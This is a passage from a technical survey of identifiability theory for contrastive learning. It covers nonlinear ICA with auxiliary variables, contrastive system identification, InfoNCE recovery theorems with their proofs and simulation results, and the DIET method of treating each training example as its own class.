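|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 2 | 3 | (1, 2) |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | (3, 1) |

The rows $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$ are not proportional, so $L$ has rank 2. The log-ratios of segments 2 and 3 to segment 1 are

$$\ell_2 = 0.896 - 0.5 z_1^2 - z_2^2, \qquad \ell_3 = 1.040 - 1.5 z_1^2 - 0.5 z_2^2.$$

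Solving for the squares gives

$$z_1^2 = 0.8(1.040 - \ell_3) - 0.4(0.896 - \ell_2), \qquad z_2^2 = 1.2(0.896 - \ell_2) - 0.4(1.040 - \ell_3).$$

A scene with factors $(1, 2)$ has $\ell_2 = -3.604$ and $\ell_3 = -2.460$, and the formulas return 1 and 4. Scenes with factors $(-1, 2)$, $(1, -2)$ and $(-1, -2)$ have the same log-ratios, so the formulas return 1 and 4 for them too, and the classifier does not need to distinguish the four scenes. A linear regression on this representation would predict the squared factors with an R² of 1 and the factors themselves with an R² of 0.

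Now suppose that $\lambda$ in segment 3 were $(3, 5)$, which makes the third row $(2, 4)$. Both log-ratios would then depend only on $z_1^2 + 2z_2^2$, and no amount of data would separate the two squares. A factor whose distribution never changes has a column of zeros in $L$ and leaves no trace at all. (Hyvärinen and Morioka turn this to advantage. An encoder with fewer outputs can recover the changing factors and ignore the rest.)

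To undo the matrix $A$, Hyvärinen and Morioka run linear ICA on the trained representation. This step needs the squares to be independent over the whole series, which doesn't follow from independence within each segment. In the table, both factors have their largest variance in segment 1, so large squares tend to occur together. In principle, one can also recover the signs, because the scenes with $z_1 = 0$ form a surface that divides the space of observations in two, and one side can be labeled plus and the other minus. Hyvärinen and Morioka concede that this may be very difficult in practice.

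### When the factors themselves come out linearly

Let each factor have a fixed variance of 1 and a mean $\mu_i(\tau)$ that changes between segments. Its log-density is $\mu_i(\tau) z_i - z_i^2/2$ plus a term that does not depend on $z_i$. The squared term is the same in every segment, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves $q(z_i) = z_i$. The representation is then an affine function of the factors, provided the means vary enough for $L$ to have full rank. InfoNCE with augmented pairs works similarly, with the partner's factors taking the place of the changing mean.

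The remaining mixing is a property of the model rather than a weakness of the algorithm. The factors are Gaussian with different means in each segment, and rotated versions of them fit the model equally well, as in classical factor analysis.

In simulations with 20 factors, time-contrastive learning recovered $q(z)$ reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, where a kernel method, an autoencoder and linear ICA all failed. Recovery improved with more segments and got harder with deeper mixing networks. Hyvärinen and Morioka also trained encoders on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine resting volunteers, divided into 12.5-second segments. They used the representations to classify whether a volunteer was hearing, seeing or feeling a stimulus, or resting. Time-contrastive learning beat the other methods they tried, and networks with three or four layers beat a single layer. The true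 factors behind such recordings are unknown, so this is evidence that the representation is useful, but not that it is linear in those factors.

### Any auxiliary variable

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, dropped both the segments and the exponential family. They return to the classifier for true and shuffled pairs and restrict its score to a sum with one term per encoder output:

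$$r(x, u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi_i(f_i(x), u).$$

The $\psi_i$ are trainable functions, and $f$ must be invertible. The factors must be independent given $u$, so that $\log p(z \mid u) = \sum_i q_i(z_i, u)$. Here $q_i$ is now the log-density of factor $i$ and can take almost any smooth form.

The main condition is the assumption of variability. For each value of $u$, the first and second derivatives of every $q_i$ with respect to $z_i$ form a vector $w(z, u)$ of length $2n$. At every point $z$, there must be $2n + 1$ values $u_0, \dots, u_{2n}$ for which the $2n$ differences $w(z, u_j) - w(z, u_0)$ are linearly independent. With two factors, this requires five values of $u$.

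The proof treats the factors as functions $z_i = v_i(y)$ of the encoder's outputs $y$. At the optimum,

$$\sum_i \psi_i(y_i, u) = \sum_i q_i(v_i(y), u) - \log p(v(y)).$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to two different outputs $y_j$ and $y_k$ makes the left side zero, because each of its terms contains only one output. The right side becomes a linear combination of the entries of $w$ plus an extra term, and neither the coefficients nor the extra term depends on $u$. Subtracting the equation for $u_0$ from the others removes the extra term, and variability then implies that every coefficient is zero. These coefficients include the products $\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_k}$, so no factor depends on more than one output.

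So each output is an invertible function of a single factor. This rules out mixing altogether, but it allows every factor to be warped.

The variability condition fails for the Gaussian factors of the worked example. The first and second derivatives of their log-densities are $-\lambda_i z_i$ and $-\lambda_i$, whose ratio is fixed at a given $z$, so the vectors $w$ span only $n$ dimensions instead of $2n$. The same happens for every family with a single sufficient statistic per factor. For these cases, a separate theorem shows that the sufficient statistics can be recovered up to a linear map, under a rank condition like that of time-contrastive learning. The variability condition can hold for Gaussians whose mean and variance both change, because the derivatives are then $-\lambda_i(z_i - \mu_i)$ and $-\lambda_i$, which can take any ratio as $\mu_i$ changes. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner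 remark that these Gaussians are also too simple, but this seems to be a slip.

In this theory, the factors are therefore recovered up to a linear transformation when $u$ affects them in a simple way. A richer influence identifies the individual factors but no longer determines their scales.

The variable $u$ can be a time index, a class label, the sound that accompanies a video or the previous observation in a series. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) connects the theory to training in which $u$ is the index of the training example. The paper also notes that these theorems describe the encoder's output before the classifier or regression function, which fits the common practice of discarding the last layers after training.

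This approach requires a recorded $u$, but *Meta-iLaD* (2026) extends the theory to time series whose dynamics change between unlabelled environments, and treats the environment as another hidden variable to recover.

### Which causal relations the premise excludes

Independence given $u$ is a strong causal assumption. It allows the factors to be correlated overall, as long as $u$ explains the correlation. For example, the object and the lamp can both be brighter in the morning if $u$ contains the time of day. But the assumption fails when one factor causes another. If the stagehand picks the lamp's hue to suit the object, the two hues are still dependent once the time is known. The assumption also fails when the factors share an unrecorded cause, such as a director who chooses both hues on a whim.

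The choice of $u$ can even create dependence between the factors. Suppose the factors are independent and $u$ is a label that says whether the hues match. Among pictures labelled "match", the object's hue predicts the lamp's. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner give a similar example to show why $u$ can't just be a function of the observation. If $x_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $u = x_1$, then $z_1 = u - z_2$, so $z_2$ determines $z_1$ once $u$ is known. An auxiliary variable has to add information that the observation doesn't contain, as the impossibility results for single observations suggest.

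If $u$ contains the previous observation, the assumption is much weaker, because it excludes only effects within a single step. Each factor may depend on all factors one step earlier. The stagehand's rule is therefore acceptable if the lamp changes one frame after the object. This depends on the frame rate, since a slow camera records a delayed effect as simultaneous.

In *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026) used this version of the premise in a theorem about video. The theorem allows delayed causal links but not simultaneous ones. They trained both kinds of encoder on the internal representations of a frozen video generator and compared the outputs with the known states of three simulated systems.

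| System | MCC, time-contrastive | MCC, generalised |
|---|---|---|
| Falling bodies | 0.694 | 0.700 |
| Robotics | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 0.628 | 0.629 |

R² was at least 0.998 in the time-contrastive runs on all three systems. Sandilya and colleagues computed it with a nonlinear regression, so it shows that the representations contain the states but not whether the two are linearly related. The MCC values are far below what they would be if each coordinate matched one undistorted factor. Mixing and warping the factors both lower the correlation used in MCC, so these values can't show which occurred.

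### Contrastive learning of dynamics

A theorem by González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, does without independent factors. They assume that the factors follow a law of motion $F$ with random disturbances:

$$z_{t+1} = F(z_t) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad x_t = g(z_t).$$

$F$ is invertible. The disturbances are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ and are independent across steps. Each factor may influence all the others through $F$, and disturbances to different factors may be correlated within a step.

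The positive for $x_t$ is the next observation, and the negatives come from random times. The model contains an encoder $f$ and a learned law of motion $\hat F$, and gives a candidate $x'$ the score

$$-\left\lVert \hat F(f(x_t)) - f(x') \right\rVert^2 - \alpha(x').$$

The term $\alpha$ corrects for the fact that the series visits some states more often than others. At the optimum the score equals the log-density ratio plus a term that depends only on the anchor. With the correct $\alpha$, this becomes

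$$-\left\lVert \hat F(h(z)) - h(z') \right\rVert^2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(F(z) - z')^\top \Sigma^{-1} (F(z) - z') + c(z).$$

Differentiate once with respect to $z'$ and once with respect to $z$. On the right, $z'$ disappears. On the left it survives only in the matrix of derivatives of $h$ at $z'$, so that matrix must be the same everywhere and $h$ must be affine. Substituting $h(z) = Lz + b$ shows that $L$ is a rotation times $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, up to a constant scale. The learned law of motion is the true one in new coordinates:

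$$\hat F(y) = L F\left(L^{-1}(y - b)\right) + b.$$

If the true law is a matrix $A$, the learned law is $LAL^{-1}$. The two matrices have the same eigenvalues, so the model recovers the rates at which the system rotates, grows or decays. The individual entries of $A$ determine which factors drive which others, and they remain unknown as long as $L$ is unknown.

Ordinary contrastive learning on neighbouring time points omits $\hat F$ and scores a candidate by its distance from the anchor. That score peaks at $z' = z$, whereas the true density peaks at $z' = F(z)$. No encoder can make the two peaks coincide if the system moves appreciably in one step.

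González Laiz and colleagues tested this on simulated series of a million time steps, which a random network turned into 50 observed variables. The table gives the R² of the factors as a percentage. "Switching" means the law of motion alternates between several matrices, and the Lorenz system is chaotic and has three variables.

| True dynamics | No dynamics model | Learned dynamics model |
|---|---|---|
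| Random disturbances only | 99.6 | 99.3 (linear) |
| Linear | 73.6 | 99.0 (linear) |
| Switching linear | 76.8 | 99.5 (switching) |
| Lorenz, weak noise | 41.0 | 94.1 (switching) |
| Lorenz, small steps and strong noise | 99.7 | 94.1 (switching) |

The last row shows that the simpler method is enough when noise dominates the motion. This may explain why CEBRA, a contrastive method for neural recordings, works without a dynamics model. The theorem requires the correction $\alpha$, but it made no substantial difference on these series, and the reported scores were computed without it.

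Recovering the factors does not guarantee a good law of motion. For the Lorenz system with weak noise, the learned law predicted one step ahead with an R² of 93.9%, compared with 93.7% for assuming no motion. Ten steps ahead, its R² fell to 34.5%, below the 55.8% for assuming no motion. On the switching system, the learned law still reached 95.5% at ten steps, so the poor predictions for the Lorenz system seem to come from approximating a chaotic system with a bank of matrices.

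On the switching data, R² was 99.5% but MCC was only 0.70, as one would expect from a representation that recovers the factors only up to a linear mixture. When González Laiz and colleagues supplied the true law of motion, MCC rose to 1.00, because most rotations of the factors would be inconsistent with that law.

The Gaussian form of the noise matters as much here as the law of motion, because the squared distance in the score has to match the form of the noise. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) relies on Gaussian noise for a related predictive objective. It reports an R² of 0.94 for recovering a moving dot's position from distorted images, but only approximate recovery in a harder nonlinear case.

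A single observation often doesn't determine the state. A photograph of a pendulum shows its angle but not which way it is swinging, so $g$ is not injective. The usual remedy is to give the encoder several successive observations. In one of González Laiz and colleagues' tests, the observations depended on a single linear combination of six factors. R² was 16% with one time step, 66% with six and 99% with a hundred. R² reached 86% with nonlinear mixing.

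Li, Moyer and colleagues (2026), in *Identify then Realize*, study this situation for physical systems with friction or conserved energy. They prove that an encoder of observation histories recovers the state up to a smooth invertible map if the histories determine the state and the representation retains enough information to predict its own future and reproduce the current observation. This result is weaker than affine recovery. They state the conditions as properties of the encoder, which a low contrastive loss makes more likely but does not guarantee.

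On real recordings, researchers can measure only the agreement between networks. González Laiz and colleagues trained encoders on neural activity from the visual cortex of mice that watched the same film ten times. Encoders from different training runs were closer to linear functions of each other with linear dynamics in the model than without, except when the positive was the next time step, where the two methods performed equally well. The advantage of including linear dynamics grew as the positive moved further ahead, up to 30 time steps, or one second.

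## When InfoNCE recovers the latent factors linearly

Ordinary contrastive learning uses only pairs with similar factors, without time stamps or a law of motion. Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem assumes a specific mathematical form for this similarity.

### The theorem

The premises are:

- The factors form a vector $z$ of length 1, so they lie on the unit sphere in $N$ dimensions, and the marginal is uniform over that sphere.
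- The pair conditional is a von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere. It is centred on the anchor and has concentration $\kappa$, so that $p(\tilde z \mid z) = e^{\kappa z^\top \tilde z}/C_p$.
- The mixing function $g$ is injective, and the recovery map $h$ is differentiable.
- The encoder has $N$ outputs, its representations have length $\sqrt{\tau\kappa}$, and it is flexible enough to reproduce the pair conditional exactly.
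- The negatives are independent draws from the marginal, and their number $M$ goes to infinity.
- Training reaches the global minimum of InfoNCE.

Under these premises,

$$h(z) = \sqrt{\tau\kappa}\,Rz$$

for some orthogonal matrix $R$.

The proof does not require the factors to be independent. The coordinates of a point on a sphere depend on each other, because their squares add up to 1. However, the vMF distribution does require all factors to vary equally within a pair, because a single number $\kappa$ controls the spread in every direction.

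### The proof

The encoder implies a pair conditional of its own:

$$q_h(\tilde z \mid z) = \frac{e^{h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)/\tau}}{C_h(z)}, \qquad C_h(z) = \int e^{h(z)^\top h(z')/\tau}\, dz'.$$

Step one relates InfoNCE to this distribution. Divide the denominator inside the loss by $M$. As $M$ grows, the positive's own term vanishes and the average over the negatives tends to its expectation, which leaves

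$$\lim_{M \to \infty} \left(\mathcal{L} - \log M\right) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)\right] + \mathbb{E}_z \log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\left[e^{h(z)^\top h(z')/\tau}\right].$$

Wang and Isola derived this limit in 2020 and named the two terms alignment and uniformity. Alignment improves when partners have similar representations, and uniformity improves when the representations as a whole spread out. Since $z'$ is uniform, the inner expectation is $C_h(z)$ divided by the surface area $|\mathcal{Z}|$ of the sphere. The right side is therefore

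$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q_h(\tilde z \mid z)\right] - \log |\mathcal{Z}|,$$

the cross-entropy between the true and the modelled pair conditional, minus a constant. With any other marginal, the expectation would weight some regions more than others and would no longer equal the integral.

Step two uses the fact that a cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. Setting $q_h = p$ and taking logarithms gives

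$$\kappa z^\top \tilde z - \log C_p = \frac{h(z)^\top h(\tilde z)}{\tau} - \log C_h(z).$$

This also holds for $\tilde z = z$. The left side is then $\kappa - \log C_p$. The right side is $\kappa - \log C_h(z)$, because $h(z)$ has squared length $\tau\kappa$. So the two constants are equal, and

$$h(z)^\top h(\tilde z) = \tau\kappa\, z^\top \tilde z.$$

(The paper's version of this equation omits $\tau$, but this does not affect the conclusion.) The encoder preserves every inner product up to one common factor.

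Step three shows that such a map must be linear. After we divide $h$ by $\sqrt{\tau\kappa}$, it preserves inner products exactly. It therefore sends the $N$ unit vectors along the axes, $e_1, \dots, e_N$, to vectors $u_1, \dots, u_N$ that have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so they form a new set of axes. For any $z$, the inner product of $h(z)$ with $u_i$ equals the inner product of $z$ with $e_i$, which is $z_i$. So $h(z) = z_1 u_1 + \dots + z_N u_N = Rz$, where $R$ is the matrix with columns $u_1, \dots, u_N$.

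Three vectors in the plane are enough to check this. Take $e_1 = (1, 0)$, $e_2 = (0, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose the encoder sends $e_1$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$. The image of $e_2$ must be perpendicular to that, so it is either $(-0.6, 0.8)$ or $(0.6, -0.8)$. Say it is $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The image of $v$ must have inner products 0.6 and 0.8 with these two vectors, and the only vector that does is

$$0.6\,(0.8, 0.6) + 0.8\,(-0.6, 0.8) = (0, 1).$$

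Rotating $v$ by about 37 degrees, the angle that takes $e_1$ to its image, gives the same result. The images of $e_1$ and $e_2$ determine where the encoder maps every other point. With the other choice for the image of $e_2$, the map would be a reflection, which is also orthogonal.

For the last step, Zimmermann and colleagues instead differentiate the inner-product equation once with respect to $z$ and once with respect to $\tilde z$, and conclude that $h$ has the same matrix of derivatives everywhere. This is why they assume differentiability. The argument from the axes needs no derivatives, but it needs the equation to hold for every pair, and equal distributions guarantee it only for almost all pairs. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap and proves the theorem without differentiability.

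This proof also uses infinitely many negatives only for convenience. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the optimal scores match the log-density ratio for any number of negatives, which directly gives the equation in step two when the marginal is uniform.

### Temperature and radius

Van den Oord and colleagues' original loss had no temperature, as *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026) points out, although Wu and colleagues used one in the same year. In the theorem, the temperature $\tau$ and the length of the representations matter only through the ratio of squared length to $\tau$, which must equal $\kappa$.

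In practice, representations usually have length 1 and the user picks the temperature $\tau$. Zaliaduonis and colleagues show that an encoder with unit-length representations and as many output dimensions as factors can match the pair conditional only if $\tau = 1/\kappa$. For $\kappa = 10$, the temperature would have to be 0.1, but $\kappa$ is unknown for real data. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest letting the network learn the length of its representations.

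A spare output also solves the problem when $\tau$ is below $1/\kappa$. Consider

$$h(z) = \left(\sqrt{\tau\kappa}\,Rz,\; \sqrt{1 - \tau\kappa}\right).$$

This vector has length 1. Its last coordinate adds the same constant to every candidate's score, which does not change the InfoNCE loss. The match is therefore exact, and the representation is affine in the factors.

If no exact match is possible, the proof fails at step two, but a linear representation still has an advantage. Suppose there are only two factors, so a scene is an angle on a circle. Each encoder output is then a sum of waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. Averaging a wave over an anchor's partners flattens it. With $\kappa = 1$, a wave that repeats once keeps 0.45 of its height, one that repeats twice 0.11, and one that repeats three times 0.02. The waves that repeat once are the sine and cosine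 of the angle, which are the factors themselves (or rotations of them). So among encoders that spread their representations evenly over the circle, those linear in the factors have the best alignment, whatever the temperature.

They also have the best uniformity, because the uniform distribution is the only one that minimises the uniformity term, as *Shared Gaussianization* (2026) proves. This makes it less surprising that a wrong temperature did little harm in the simulations. It does not prove the result for mismatched temperatures, since another encoder might trade some uniformity for better alignment.

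### Boxes and other convex bodies

A sphere is a poor description of the factors in 3DIdent, each of which varies separately between two limits. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore proved a second version of the theorem for convex bodies, such as a box. The marginal is again uniform, and the pair conditional is

$$p(\tilde z \mid z) = \frac{e^{-\delta(z, \tilde z)}}{C_p(z)}.$$

Here $\delta$ is a distance that comes from a norm, or an increasing function of that distance, such as the squared Euclidean distance. The loss uses $-\delta(f(x), f(\tilde x))/\tau$ as the score instead of the dot product, and the representations no longer have a fixed length.

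The proof follows the same path. At the optimum, the two pair conditionals match. Setting $\tilde z = z$ makes both distances zero, so the normalising constants agree, and what remains is

$$\delta(h(z), h(\tilde z)) = \tau\,\delta(z, \tilde z).$$

The encoder preserves distances up to a constant factor. Mankiewicz proved in 1972 that a distance-preserving map from one convex body onto another is affine. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) still describes the two versions as orthogonal recovery on the sphere and affine recovery on convex bodies.

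When $\delta$ is based on Euclidean distance, the result is stronger than "affine" implies. A map that multiplies every distance by the same number can rotate, reflect, rescale and shift the factors, but it can't stretch one factor relative to another.

In a box, unlike on a sphere, partners are not uniformly distributed even if anchors are, because a partner can't lie beyond a wall. If the steps from anchor to partner follow a narrow normal distribution truncated at the wall, the density of partners at the wall is only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ times that of anchors. The premise about negatives still holds if they come from the anchors' distribution, but it fails slightly if they come from the partners'. SimCLR takes negatives from both. *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* calls it unrealistic to assume that anchors and partners ever have exactly the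 same distribution.

### Why some distances identify the axes

Suppose the distance is

$$\delta(z, \tilde z) = \sum_i |z_i - \tilde z_i|^p.$$

With $p = 2$, the pair conditional is a normal distribution, which looks the same in every direction, so it contains no information about the axes. With $p = 1$, it is a Laplace distribution, and a step of $(1, 0)$ is as likely as a step of $(0.5, 0.5)$. Rotating the step $(1, 0)$ by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$. The rotation preserves the step's length of 1 only for $p = 2$. The length becomes 1.41 for $p = 1$ and 0.89 for $p = 3$.

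Zimmermann and colleagues cite a known theorem to show that for every $p \geq 1$ other than 2, the only linear maps that preserve this distance reorder the factors and flip their signs. The reason is short. Let $a$ and $b$ be the images of unit steps along two different axes. The two steps have distance 1 from the origin, and their sum and difference have distance 2. A map that preserves distances must therefore satisfy

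$$\sum_k \left(|a_k + b_k|^p + |a_k - b_k|^p\right) = 4 = 2\sum_k \left(|a_k|^p + |b_k|^p\right).$$

For $p = 2$, the two sides are equal in every coordinate for any $a$ and $b$, so the equation rules out very little. In every coordinate where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are both nonzero, the left side is smaller than the right for $p < 2$ and larger for $p > 2$. These differences all have the same sign for a given $p$, so they can't cancel, and no coordinate can contain both steps. Each coordinate of the representation therefore depends on one factor.

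This is a stronger guarantee than linear recovery, but it requires the loss to use the same $p$ as the data.

### Ten simulated factors

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorems with ten factors. The mixing function was a network with three hidden layers and random weights, and the encoder was a network with six hidden layers. They trained the encoder for 300,000 steps on batches of 6,144 and averaged the results over five runs. Only the setup in the first row of the table satisfies all the assumptions about the data and the model.

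| Latent space and marginal | True pair conditional | Conditional implied by the loss | R² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, uniform | vMF, κ = 1 | vMF, κ = 1 | 99.42 |
| Sphere, uniform | vMF, κ = 10 | vMF, κ = 1 | 99.86 |
| Sphere, uniform | Laplace | vMF, κ = 1 | 99.91 |
| Sphere, normal | Laplace | vMF, κ = 1 | 99.02 |
| Box, uniform | Laplace | Exponent 3, unbounded | 99.70 |
| Unbounded, normal | Normal | Normal, unbounded | 98.76 |
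| Unbounded, Laplace | Normal | Normal, unbounded | 98.13 |

A network trained on the true factors scored about 99.7%, so there was almost no room for improvement. But a linear regression on the raw observations already had an R² of 62% to 68%, which means the mixing, though nonlinear, was much closer to linear than a renderer's.

The setting that satisfies the theorem scored lower than the same setting with the wrong $\kappa$. In ten dimensions, $\kappa = 1$ is a very weak concentration, with an average cosine between an anchor and its partner of about 0.10, compared with 0.63 for $\kappa = 10$. More similar pairs contain more information about the factors, which probably outweighed the mismatch.

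The results are different for MCC. In every row of the next table, the factors are uniform over a box. Dashes mark scores the paper does not report.

| True pair conditional | Encoder's output space | Conditional implied by the loss | R² (%) | MCC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Unbounded | Laplace | – | 98.57 |
| Exponent 3 | Unbounded | Exponent 3 | – | 99.85 |
| Normal | Box | Normal | – | 99.77 |
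| Normal | Unbounded | Normal | 99.60 | 58.26 |
| Laplace | Unbounded | Normal | 99.64 | 59.67 |
| Normal | Unbounded | Exponent 3 | 99.69 | 43.80 |

In the last three rows, the encoder recovered the factors almost perfectly up to an affine map, but its coordinates did not align with them. The MCC of 43.80% is lower than the 46.55% of the raw observations. The encoder can find the axes only if both the data and the loss distinguish them. A Laplace conditional makes the axes distinguishable in the data, but a loss based on squared distance treats all directions alike and can't use that information. The data don't distinguish the axes when the conditional is normal, so an exponent of 3 in the loss doesn't help.

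The third row is the exception, with an MCC of 99.77% even though the conditional is normal. Here the encoder's outputs were confined to a box, and the only distance-preserving maps of a cube onto itself reorder and flip its axes. Knowing the shape of the latent space can therefore replace knowing $p$.

### When the marginal is too narrow

The normal marginals in the first table violate the uniformity assumption but lower R² very little. Zimmermann and colleagues concentrated the marginal step by step, around a pole of the sphere or the centre of the box, to find where recovery fails. R² stayed high at first but fell drastically once the marginal was more concentrated than the pair conditional. They attribute the drop to positives and negatives becoming indistinguishable.

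The optimal score suggests a further reason why the breaking point lies where it does. Take one factor whose marginal is normal with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and draw its partner from a normal distribution around it with standard deviation $\sigma$. Up to terms that don't depend on the partner, the log-density ratio is

$$-\frac{(\tilde z - z)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\tilde z^2}{2 s^2}.$$

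The loss accounts for only the first term. If $s$ is much larger than $\sigma$, the second term hardly matters. If $s$ is smaller than $\sigma$, the second term dominates, and the required score rises without limit as the partner moves away from the centre. A score equal to minus a squared distance can't do that.

### Dropping the uniform marginal

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *AggNCE*, object that the true marginal is uniform only in an ideal case. They instead assume that the factors follow an exponential family given a recorded variable, the image's index, much as in time-contrastive learning. Their loss replaces the positive's representation with the average representation of $B$ augmented views of the same image.

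They prove that if two models assign the same distribution to the augmented views, the average sufficient statistic over the $B$ views in one model is an invertible affine function of the average in the other. For simple families, the statistic is the factor vector itself. If the views scatter around the original image's factors, their average approaches those factors as $B$ grows, and reducing the error to $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ views.

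The link between this theorem and training is weak. Cui and colleagues rely on InfoNCE being an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of a pair, but minimising an upper bound does not guarantee that the model's distribution matches the true one, which the theorem requires. They also derive that the views' factors average to the original's, but a bounded latent space can break the symmetry and normalisation assumptions behind this result. For example, if the latent space is a box and the original lies on a wall, views that scatter with a standard deviation of 0.05 before truncation at the wall will average about 0.04 away from it.

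The experiments measure only classification accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 91.47% with InfoNCE to 93.39% with ten views, and on ImageNet-100 it rose from 69.40% to 71.51% with three views. Averaging views evidently helps accuracy, but these results don't show whether the representation is closer to linear in the factors.

A more direct solution is to add the missing term to the score. Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, allow any marginal whose support is connected, and they widen the pair conditional to

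$$p(\tilde z \mid z) = \frac{Q(\tilde z)}{Z(z)}\,e^{-d(z, \tilde z)}.$$

The function $Q$ makes some partners more likely than others regardless of the anchor, and $Z$ normalises the density. For example, $Q$ could give higher density to scenes in which the lamp's hue matches the object's. The factors may then depend on each other even when the anchor is known, which the theorems for auxiliary variables assume does not occur.

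For InfoNCE, the new score is $-d(f(x), f(\tilde x)) - \tilde\alpha(f(\tilde x))$, where a small extra network learns $\tilde\alpha$. At the optimum,

$$d(h(z), h(\tilde z)) + \tilde\alpha(h(\tilde z)) = d(z, \tilde z) - \log Q(\tilde z) + \log p(\tilde z) + c(z).$$

Write $b(z) = \tilde\alpha(h(z)) + \log Q(z) - \log p(z)$. Setting $\tilde z = z$ shows that $c(z) = b(z)$, and therefore

$$d(h(z), h(\tilde z)) - d(z, \tilde z) = b(z) - b(\tilde z).$$

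Swapping $z$ and $\tilde z$ leaves the left side unchanged and reverses the sign of the right side, so both sides must be zero. The encoder therefore preserves distances again, so it is affine by Mankiewicz's theorem. This works for any number of negatives and any open, connected latent space, even a non-convex one. If $d$ is a sum of $p$-th powers, the encoder recovers the factors up to order, sign and scale for every positive $p$ other than 2, including values below 1.

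The same equations show that without $\tilde\alpha$, as in ordinary InfoNCE, the proof requires $Q$ to be proportional to $p$. This holds when the marginal is uniform and $Q$ is constant. It also holds for a marginal of any shape if each point's partner is drawn from the dataset with a probability that falls off exponentially with $d$, because $Q$ then equals the marginal.

Matthes and colleagues tested this with ten simulated factors. In one setting, the factors are correlated within a box and $Q$ is a checkerboard, whose white squares are ten times as likely as the black ones. In another, they lie in a hollow ball and are denser towards the inside. A third setting, a grid of separate cubes, is not connected, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Matthes and colleagues report these R² scores for InfoNCE:

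| Latent space | Exponent $p$ | R² with learned $\tilde\alpha$ (%) | R² with constant $\tilde\alpha$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 1 | 99.88 | 99.91 |
| Plain box | 5 | 94.31 | 99.13 |
| Box with checkerboard | 1 | 99.80 | 99.71 |
| Box with checkerboard | 3 | 99.76 | 99.70 |
| Hollow ball | 1 | 99.51 | 98.91 |
| Hollow ball | 3 | 96.78 | 95.64 |
| Separate cubes | 5 | 88.74 | 83.73 |

The correction adds at most about one percentage point in the checkerboard and hollow-ball settings, where the theory requires it. On the plain box with an exponent of 5, where it is unnecessary, the score is almost five points lower with the correction, although the two runs averaged for that score differed widely. The gains are probably small because the distance term changes much faster than $\log p - \log Q$ when the pair conditional is narrow. The correction might matter more near the breaking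 point that Zimmermann and colleagues found, but these tests don't cover that case.

The form of the score had a much larger effect. Spectral contrastive learning, a related method, normally scores pairs by their dot product. With that score, its R² on the hollow ball was 23% for $p = 3$ and 20% for $p = 5$. R² rose to 96% in both cases when the method used the distance-based score and learned corrections.

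A pair conditional can also be too narrow. In a box with sides of length 1, the distance term can be as large as $N/\sigma^p$, where $\sigma$ is the width of the conditional. With ten factors and $\sigma = 0.05$, that is 200 for $p = 1$ and 80,000 for $p = 3$. The exponentials of the resulting scores round to zero in computer arithmetic. Matthes and colleagues found that recovery worsened as they added factors and as the conditional narrowed, especially for larger $p$.

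Their theorem still requires the distance in the loss to match the distance in the data, which they acknowledge is a strong restriction. For example, if hue varies ten times as much as position within a pair, the distance in the loss has to weight the two factors accordingly, even though the user can observe neither.

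## Giving every training example its own class

InfoNCE compares the representations of two pictures, so the theorems about it depend on how an anchor's partners are distributed around it and how often each scene occurs. Another way to train without labels is to number the training examples from 1 to $N$, randomly alter one of them, and have the network predict its number from the altered picture. Each example is then its own class, and the network processes one picture at a time.

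### DIET and its loss

Balestriero (2023), in *Unsupervised Learning on a DIET*, proposed this as a complete training method. DIET is short for "datum index as target". The encoder $f$ turns the altered picture into $d$ numbers, and a linear classifier without bias terms has a weight vector $w_i$ for each example. In the notation of Reizinger and colleagues, who analysed the method, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(f, W, \beta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x, i)}\left[-\log \frac{e^{\beta\, w_i^\top f(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\beta\, w_j^\top f(x)}}\right],$$

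where $x$ is an altered copy of example $i$ and $\beta$ plays the part of $1/\tau$.

InfoNCE becomes this loss if a trained weight vector replaces each candidate's representation and the sum runs over the whole dataset instead of a batch. The model has no projection head, so a theorem about $f$ applies to the representation that users keep after training.

This method can require a lot of memory. For ImageNet's 1.2 million images and an encoder with 2,048 outputs, the classifier has about 2.5 billion weights, roughly a hundred times as many as a ResNet-50 encoder. Balestriero suggests training on a subset when the dataset is large. *DIET-CP* (2025) avoids the problem by using the method only to adapt pretrained networks to a new kind of image, with 1,000 images per task.

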